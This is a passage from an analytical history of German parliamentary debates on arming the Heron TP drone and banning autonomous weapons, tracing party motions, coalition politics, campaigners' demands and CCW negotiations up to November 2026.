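The FDP had tabled the opposite motion, *Schutz der Soldatinnen und Soldaten der Bundeswehr durch die Beschaffung von bewaffneten Drohnen stärken* (paper 19/15675), on 4 December 2019. Faber, Lambsdorff and colleagues (2019) wanted the government to buy or lease armable drones as soon as possible. They considered these drones essential in Afghanistan and Mali, where they saw the danger growing. As safeguards, the motion required a human to stay "in the loop" whenever the Bundeswehr used an unmanned system, and the government to state that the constitution forbids targeted killings with any weapon.

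Every other group voted against the FDP in the defence committee on 18 December 2019, although two of them also wanted armed drones. Otte, Möller and colleagues (2019), in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses*, give their reasons:

- The CDU/CSU referred to the coalition agreement and complained that the motion mixed armed drones with autonomous weapons.
- The SPD wanted a deeper debate first and rejected a hasty decision.
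- The AfD shared the aim but found technical faults in the text. It had tabled a similar motion of its own in October, and it abstained in the budget committee.
- Die Linke said that states had so far used such drones for targeted killings and not to protect soldiers.
- The Greens said that the motion anticipated the result of an open debate.

The CDU/CSU's complaint about autonomous weapons is odd, because the FDP's text never mentions them and its requirement of human control would rule them out. The coalition agreement better explains the vote, since it bound the CDU/CSU to a partner that was not ready.

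A year later the Greens had decided against armed drones. In *Keine Beschaffung bewaffneter Drohnen für die Bundeswehr* (paper 19/25293), Keul, Bause and colleagues (2020) called on the government neither to buy nor to use them. They wrote that none of the Bundeswehr's eleven armed missions offered a scenario for using armed drones, and that the government knew of no case in which an ally's armed drone had supported German troops in Afghanistan. Much of their passage on alliance pressure closely follows Marxsen's evidence. They also warned that competition and technical progress could eventually take the decision over life and death away from humans, though they acknowledged that armed drones were not fully automated weapons.

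This brought the Greens very close to Die Linke, but Die Linke opposed the Bundeswehr's missions abroad altogether. The Greens accepted that the Bundestag must equip the soldiers it sends abroad as well as possible, and disputed only that armed drones would protect them. They therefore had more room to change their position if they became convinced that the drones did protect soldiers.

### How the SPD withheld its consent in December 2020

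The SPD had been postponing the decision since 2013. That year's coalition agreement, quoted in Pletsch's *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020), required a careful examination of all legal, security and ethical questions before Germany bought new kinds of weapons, especially unmanned aircraft. In June 2017, shortly before an election, the defence committee took the Heron TP contract off its agenda because the SPD said that society had not debated the matter enough. The 2018 coalition agreement then allowed the Heron TP lease but postponed the decision on weapons.

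The defence ministry held its debate in May and June 2020, during the first wave of the coronavirus, and declared it over on 3 July. The SPD secured a further hearing, held on 5 October. The party then seemed ready to agree, and the ministry had a contract for the missiles prepared. On 7 December an FDP motion (paper 19/25022), signed by the party's leader, Lindner (2020), called on the government to arm the Heron TP quickly.

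The SPD refused within days. Its co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans said that the line between defending soldiers and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin, and that the Bundestag had not debated the issue enough. The party's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, resigned in protest. Eva Högl, a Social Democrat and parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, had argued that armed drones would make soldiers safer.

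Few people outside the SPD accepted the claim that the debate had been too short. The Green member Tobias Lindner said that all the arguments had been made and that the SPD had to choose a side. The drone researcher Franke (2021) wrote in *Drohnenkrieg* that Germans had debated hardly any other security question so intensively for years. The SPD had a fair complaint about the ministry's events, which took place during a pandemic. But both supporters and opponents had since spoken at the October hearing, and the party more likely refused because it was divided.

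Campaigners had tried to exploit that division. Mottern, an American activist who took part from abroad, says that former US drone personnel spoke to about ten key SPD members on 3 December. The parliamentary group discussed their written arguments on 7 December and confirmed the refusal in an internal vote on 15 December. Regional SPD bodies had already passed resolutions against armed drones, and 84 per cent of delegates at the Berlin SPD's November convention had voted for a ban. Mottern was celebrating his own side's victory and may overstate its role, but the regional SPD resolutions make his account credible.

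Two days after the internal vote, the plenary debated Die Linke's motion together with a new one from the Greens, which was due to go to committee. Otte called both motions "shabby" and accused the SPD of breaking its word. He also blamed Olaf Scholz, the finance minister and SPD candidate for chancellor, for not passing on the funding request. The Greens supported Die Linke's motion, according to Mottern. The motion failed, and would have failed even with the SPD's votes, because the CDU/CSU, the FDP and the AfD together had a majority.

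Much depended on the SPD's place in the government. A majority of the Bundestag wanted to arm the Heron TP in 2020, and during Otte's speech the AfD member Gerold Otten called on the CDU/CSU to open up the vote. But the coalition's rule against shifting majorities, which helped to defeat Die Linke's motions, also kept the drones unarmed.

The motions themselves probably contributed little to the delay. The SPD had negotiated the clauses that required a debate, and it used them in 2017 and 2020 without endorsing a ban. But Die Linke reminded the coalition of those clauses in 2018 and 2020, and SPD members who opposed armed drones could have supported its motion. Its work outside parliament may have mattered more. Mottern says that Die Linke and the Greens supported the founding of the *Drohnen-Kampagne*, a network of peace groups, in 2013, and that several leading Social Democrats signed its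 first appeal. Its activists lobbied SPD members in 2020.

### How the next coalition armed the Heron TP

In March 2021 the SPD's executive asked a working group led by Herta Däubler-Gmelin, a former justice minister, to examine the question. The group reported on 12 October, about two weeks after an election that made the SPD the largest party. It concluded, with two members dissenting, that Germany could consider arming drones to protect soldiers on missions abroad.

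But all members agreed on the conditions. The government would have to prohibit extrajudicial killings and publish binding rules for using the drones. Each Bundestag mandate would have to allow armed drones explicitly, and their operators would have to be in the mission area, so nobody could order a strike from Germany. The SPD group also categorically rejected autonomous weapons and wanted the next government to support negotiations on a binding CCW protocol against them. This position was very close to the Greens' treaty motion, which the SPD had voted down in January 2020.

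The Greens' position also shifted. Before their party conference in June 2021, a group of members proposed accepting armed drones under certain conditions in *Änderungsantrag zu PB.I-01* (Jende, 2021). They still feared that the drones would lower the threshold for using force, but conceded that they could protect troops, especially from ambushes. They wanted to allow their use only when soldiers or innocent civilians were in danger, with an explicit mandate and regular reports to parliament.

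After the election, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP formed a government under Scholz. Their coalition agreement allowed armed drones under certain conditions, according to Rassbach's *Presseberichte über die Debatte über Bewaffnung von Drohnen auf dem Bundesparteitag*, a collection of press reports on the SPD's conference of 11 December 2021. At the conference, the SPD's youth wing objected and made the party executive agree to discuss the matter again.

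Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and on 6 April the Bundestag's budget committee approved the purchase of weapons for the Heron TP. Nienaber (2022) described the decision as part of the wider change in defence policy that followed the invasion. The war probably hastened the purchase, but the coalition had accepted armed drones in principle months earlier.

The committee approved 140 missiles, 60 of them for training. GNA's *German lawmakers clear way for purchase of armed drones*, which mistakenly counts the missiles as drones, puts the cost at 152.6 million euros, including equipment and infrastructure. Israel still had to agree. The Bundeswehr may fire the missiles only with the Bundestag's explicit approval, as Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs* notes. The coalition therefore kept one of the SPD's main conditions.

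The CDU/CSU welcomed the purchase but not the conditions. Frei (2022), in *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*, called the SPD's change of course implausible and accused the coalition of distrusting the Bundeswehr. GNA does not break down the committee vote by group, but reports Die Linke's opposition. Janine Wissler, the party's co-leader, said that weapons on drones were for killing and did not protect lives.

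## The party's position since 2021 and the demands of Stop Killer Robots

In August 2022, four months after the budget committee approved missiles for the Heron TP drone, Die Linke raised autonomous weapons again in a *Kleine Anfrage*, a list of questions that the government must answer in writing. The Bundestag does not vote on such questions, so they put pressure on the government without requiring the other parties to take a position.

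Al-Dailami, Hunko and Nastić asked 24 questions in *Internationale Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme* (paper 20/3147). They wanted international law to outlaw autonomous weapons, and much of their criticism concerned two words that the SPD, Greens and FDP added to the government's position when they formed their coalition in 2021. The 2018 coalition agreement had rejected autonomous weapons outside human control, but the new coalition rejected only "lethal" ones that are "completely" outside human control. Read literally, "lethal" excludes a weapon that only attacks radar stations, and "completely" excludes any weapon over which a person keeps some control.

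Al-Dailami and colleagues argued that nobody can draw a clear line between partly and fully autonomous weapons, because some components of a modern system may act alone while people control the rest. This is a good objection to the word "completely", but it is also a problem for their own demand, because a ban needs a clear line too. They listed the Patriot as a highly autonomous system but did not say whether Germany would have to give it up.

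They had better evidence for their argument that autonomous weapons were no longer hypothetical. They cited a UN report according to which Turkish Kargu-2 drones had autonomously attacked a convoy and retreating troops in Libya in 2020, though they acknowledged that nobody had reliably documented how many people such weapons had killed. They also cited a 2019 Ipsos survey in which 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, against 61 per cent across 26 countries. The survey predates the war in Ukraine, which may have changed some people's views.

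### The split and the change of members

The government's answer, paper 20/3631, is known only from a second set of questions, *Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme* (paper 20/10988), which Al-Dailami, Nastić and colleagues asked in April 2024. They complained that the government had refused to comment on the coalition agreement because the agreement was not an official government document. The government had defined fully autonomous weapons as those subject to "no framework of human control". The questioners called this a philosophical matter rather than a technical one, and asked whether a weapon would meet the definition if a person could only start and abort it.

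That was the most useful question in either paper, because a yes or no answer would have settled many real cases. Under the wording of the Greens' 2019 treaty motion, such a weapon would be legal because a human can still intervene.

By then the questioners were asking on behalf of the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), which Wagenknecht and her allies had founded after leaving Die Linke. All three politicians who wrote the 2022 questions had joined BSW, as had Amira Mohamed Ali, who had signed those questions as a leader of Die Linke's parliamentary group, and Sevim Dağdelen, a lead signatory of the moratorium motion. Four of the 16 members named on Pflüger and colleagues' 2021 motion against FCAS were now in BSW. As far as their papers show, the two parties did not fall out over autonomous weapons, but Die Linke lost several of the people who had worked on the issue.

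Die Linke returned as a full parliamentary group in 2025 and could again table motions. It does not appear to have tabled a new motion for a ban on autonomous weapons or a German moratorium since then. Its disarmament motions have dealt with other weapons. In May 2026, for example, *Mehr deutsches Engagement für nukleare Abrüstung* (Becker, Akbulut and colleagues, 2026) called for more German work on nuclear disarmament, and *Keine Stationierung von Mittelstreckenraketen in Deutschland* (Thoden, Becker and colleagues, 2026) opposed stationing American medium-range missiles in Germany.

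On military AI, the group again chose written questions. In December, Vogtschmidt, Becker and colleagues (2025) asked about Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants, in *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen*. Citing press investigations, they wrote that Lavender had marked more than 37,000 people as possible targets and that operators often had about 20 seconds to intervene. The army had reportedly accepted up to 15 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking target and over 100 for a senior one.

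Lavender is software that picks people as targets, not a weapon. If a person must approve each attack, it belongs at level 3 of Sharkey's scale at most, and a ban on weapons outside human control would not cover it. Die Linke had therefore moved on to a problem that its old motions did not address. Twenty seconds is hardly enough time for a person to check whether the software has picked the right target.

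The group asked whether international law allows armed forces to delegate lethal targeting decisions, even in part, to algorithms, and whether knowingly accepting up to 100 civilian deaths per attack is illegal. In January 2026, the Bundesregierung (2026) gave a single answer to these and several other questions, saying that international law applies to military AI and that preserving human control is of central importance. It did not address the 100 deaths or say whether such delegation is lawful. It knew in general that Israel used AI to collect and pre-screen targets, but said it had no details and had licensed no related exports in the past five years.

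### Attack drones for the brigade in Lithuania

One of the 2022 questions was whether the government planned to equip the Bundeswehr with loitering munitions. On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the purchase of two types, the HX-2 and the Virtus, from the German companies Helsing and Stark Defence respectively. The first orders are worth 540 million euros, according to dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), and the defence ministry plans to buy tens of thousands of drones in total. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, puts each contract at about 269 million euros and reports that the drones will go first to Germany's armoured brigade in Lithuania.

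Militarnyi's *Bundestag Cuts Funding for Kamikaze Drones for German Army* reports that the ministry originally planned to spend about 4.4 billion euros, which the committee cut to 2 billion. Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) explains that each manufacturer is limited to one billion euros, and any order beyond that needs a new parliamentary vote. In April the ministry also asked the committee to approve loitering munitions from Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, according to Tassev in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*.

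These conditions concern money and quantities, whereas those for the Heron TP concerned the use of force. The SPD had hesitated for years over five leased drones, but Defence Minister Boris Pistorius, a Social Democrat, was now asking for thousands of attack drones.

Before the vote, Pflüger, who had led Die Linke's motion against FCAS, wrote in an article for the research group IMI that Germany was about to buy dedicated attack drones for the first time with hardly any political debate. He said people were arguing about whether the drones worked. He was right about the contrast with the Heron TP, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given supporters of armed drones a national defence argument that they lacked in 2020.

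The terms "armed drone" and "autonomous weapon" do not settle how to classify these munitions, because a person may or may not choose the target. The classification depends on how much the software does after launch, which an update can change. AfD members noted in their preface to questions answered in the Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025) that a Helsing drone intended for Ukraine would reportedly be steered by neither radio nor GPS. An operator who has no link to a drone cannot call it off.

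### How the government and the other parties see human control

The CDU/CSU and the SPD have governed together again since 2025, and their government set out its position on 1 April 2026. In the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), an answer to the AfD, it distinguished three kinds of weapon:

- weapons with automated functions
- weapons with autonomous functions under human control
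- fully autonomous weapons beyond human control.

The government rejects the last kind and says it is working internationally for a ban, using the word *Verbot*, which is clearer than *Ächtung*. For weapons with autonomous functions, it wants international rules. In 2020 the CDU/CSU complained that nobody could ban weapons without a definition. Its own government now supports a ban using a rough definition, which partly answers that complaint.

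But the government did not explain what a person must be able to do for a weapon to count as under human control. When the AfD members asked about drone swarms too large for people to control, it replied that the Bundeswehr always uses AI within the law and its rules of engagement. When they asked who is responsible if faulty software attacks civilians, it said that lawyers could assess this only case by case. Both replies are defensible, but a manufacturer could not work out from them what to build. The government was more definite about the need for the weapons. It said that AI-supported weapons are necessary for the armed forces and that a credible NATO deterrent, including AI-supported loitering munitions, is essential to German security.

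The AfD wants Germany to move faster. Its members called significant human control a "dogma" and argued that requiring it contradicts the demand for algorithmic speed. They also listed civilian-only research clauses at universities and data protection among the obstacles. The contradiction is real for defences against fast missiles, because people often react too slowly. It is much weaker for a drone that circles over an area looking for a target, because its operator usually has more time. The AfD members also called the purchase of loitering munitions remarkable, given that governments had struggled for almost two decades to give the Bundeswehr armed drones. Pflüger agreed that it was remarkable, but he deplored the purchase, while they welcomed it.

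In February 2026 the Greens raised concerns about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark Defence, according to Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. This reported objection was about the weapon's supplier, not its autonomy. In 2020 the Greens had opposed armed drones altogether.

### Stop Killer Robots and its German members

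Outside parliament, Die Linke's allies on autonomous weapons included Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that launched its campaign in 2013. Its German supporters wrote to Foreign Minister Heiko Maas on 10 March 2019 (Stop Killer Robots, 2019). The twelve signatories represented groups including Human Rights Watch, Greenpeace, Oxfam, the Protestant and Catholic aid agencies Brot für die Welt and Misereor, and the pacifist association DFG-VK. Jürgen Altmann, who later gave evidence to the Bundestag's disarmament subcommittee, signed for a committee of scientists.

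They asked Maas to call explicitly in Geneva for a binding ban, or to demand negotiations on one. They also wanted a national moratorium until states agreed on a legally binding instrument. The Greens set almost the same condition in their motion three months later. Both 2019 moratorium motions were clearly in line with what the campaign wanted from Germany.

The SPD later objected that a ban treaty would not attract the military powers, but the letter's signatories had already written that the Franco-German declaration would probably not bring in the United States, Russia or Israel either. They also warned that German and French companies were testing swarm technology for a future combat aircraft, the kind of joint project a German moratorium could have affected.

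The table compares the letter with Die Linke's motions and the government's position.

| | Stop Killer Robots letter, 2019 | Die Linke's motions | Government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Autonomous weapons, mainly fully autonomous ones | Autonomous weapons; also FCAS, which it calls partly autonomous | Fully autonomous weapons beyond human control |
| Ban or regulation | Binding ban | Binding ban | Ban on these, rules for weapons with autonomous functions |
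| Human control | Warns of its loss, sets no test | Objects to its loss, sets no test | "Central", but sets no test |
| National moratorium | Yes, until a binding instrument exists | Yes | None announced |
| Remotely piloted armed drones | Not mentioned | Opposed | In use |

The last row shows the main difference between the campaign and the party. The letter's legal argument is that a robot can hardly tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage. With a piloted drone, a human makes those judgements. Some of the letter's other warnings, such as a lower threshold for using force, would also apply to piloted drones, but the signatories did not draw that conclusion. The letter therefore does not support Die Linke's rejection of the Heron TP, but it does not endorse the drone either.

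Activists who opposed both armed drones and autonomous weapons had a separate platform. In 2020, FIfF, an association of computer professionals, and ten other organisations belonged to a German working group against armed drones. The group demanded that the Heron TP remain unarmed, and called for an end to the Eurodrone and the American air base at Ramstein and for the outlawing (*Ächtung*) of lethal autonomous weapons. These demands are much closer to Die Linke's programme than those in the letter to Maas.

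The campaign's German members have since used a broad definition of autonomous weapons. A policy paper by DFG-VK (2024) starts from the Red Cross description, which includes weapons that the German government excludes. The campaign itself now measures support for a "legally binding instrument". This term is wider than the "ban" of 2019, because such an instrument can prohibit some weapons and regulate others.

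### The Geneva talks up to November 2026

The United States, Russia, Britain and others vetoed an attempt to ban autonomous weapons under the CCW at the end of 2021, according to the 2022 questions from Al-Dailami and colleagues. In March 2022, 23 states called on the expert group to work towards prohibiting autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, but Germany did not sign the call.

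Germany and France contributed to a paper that proposed banning fully autonomous weapons, according to *Stellungnahme Anja Dahlmann*, written evidence from May 2023. Five years earlier the two countries had proposed only a political declaration, so this was a real move towards what Die Linke and the Greens had demanded. Dahlmann found the proposals in Geneva promising but saw no consensus for them. Some 70 states led by Austria had already used the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, to press for more progress. She took this as a hint that the talks might move to another forum.

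In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new CCW protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Germany was not one of the seven. That does not prove it opposed the proposal, but a government that says it is working for a ban could have joined two of its EU neighbours in making it.

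A Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) takes the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls. At the CCW review conference the following month, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In 2018 only 28 had favoured a ban, though the two figures measure different things.

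The conference of 128 member states ended on 20 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The expert group will continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

Die Linke's FCAS motion called for a moratorium until UN negotiations on a ban succeeded. If the Bundestag had adopted it, the moratorium would still be in force. It is less certain that it would have stopped the purchase of the HX-2 and the Virtus. The government's definition of autonomous weapons excludes them as long as a person keeps some control over them, while the Red Cross definition includes them if they can select and attack a target on their own.
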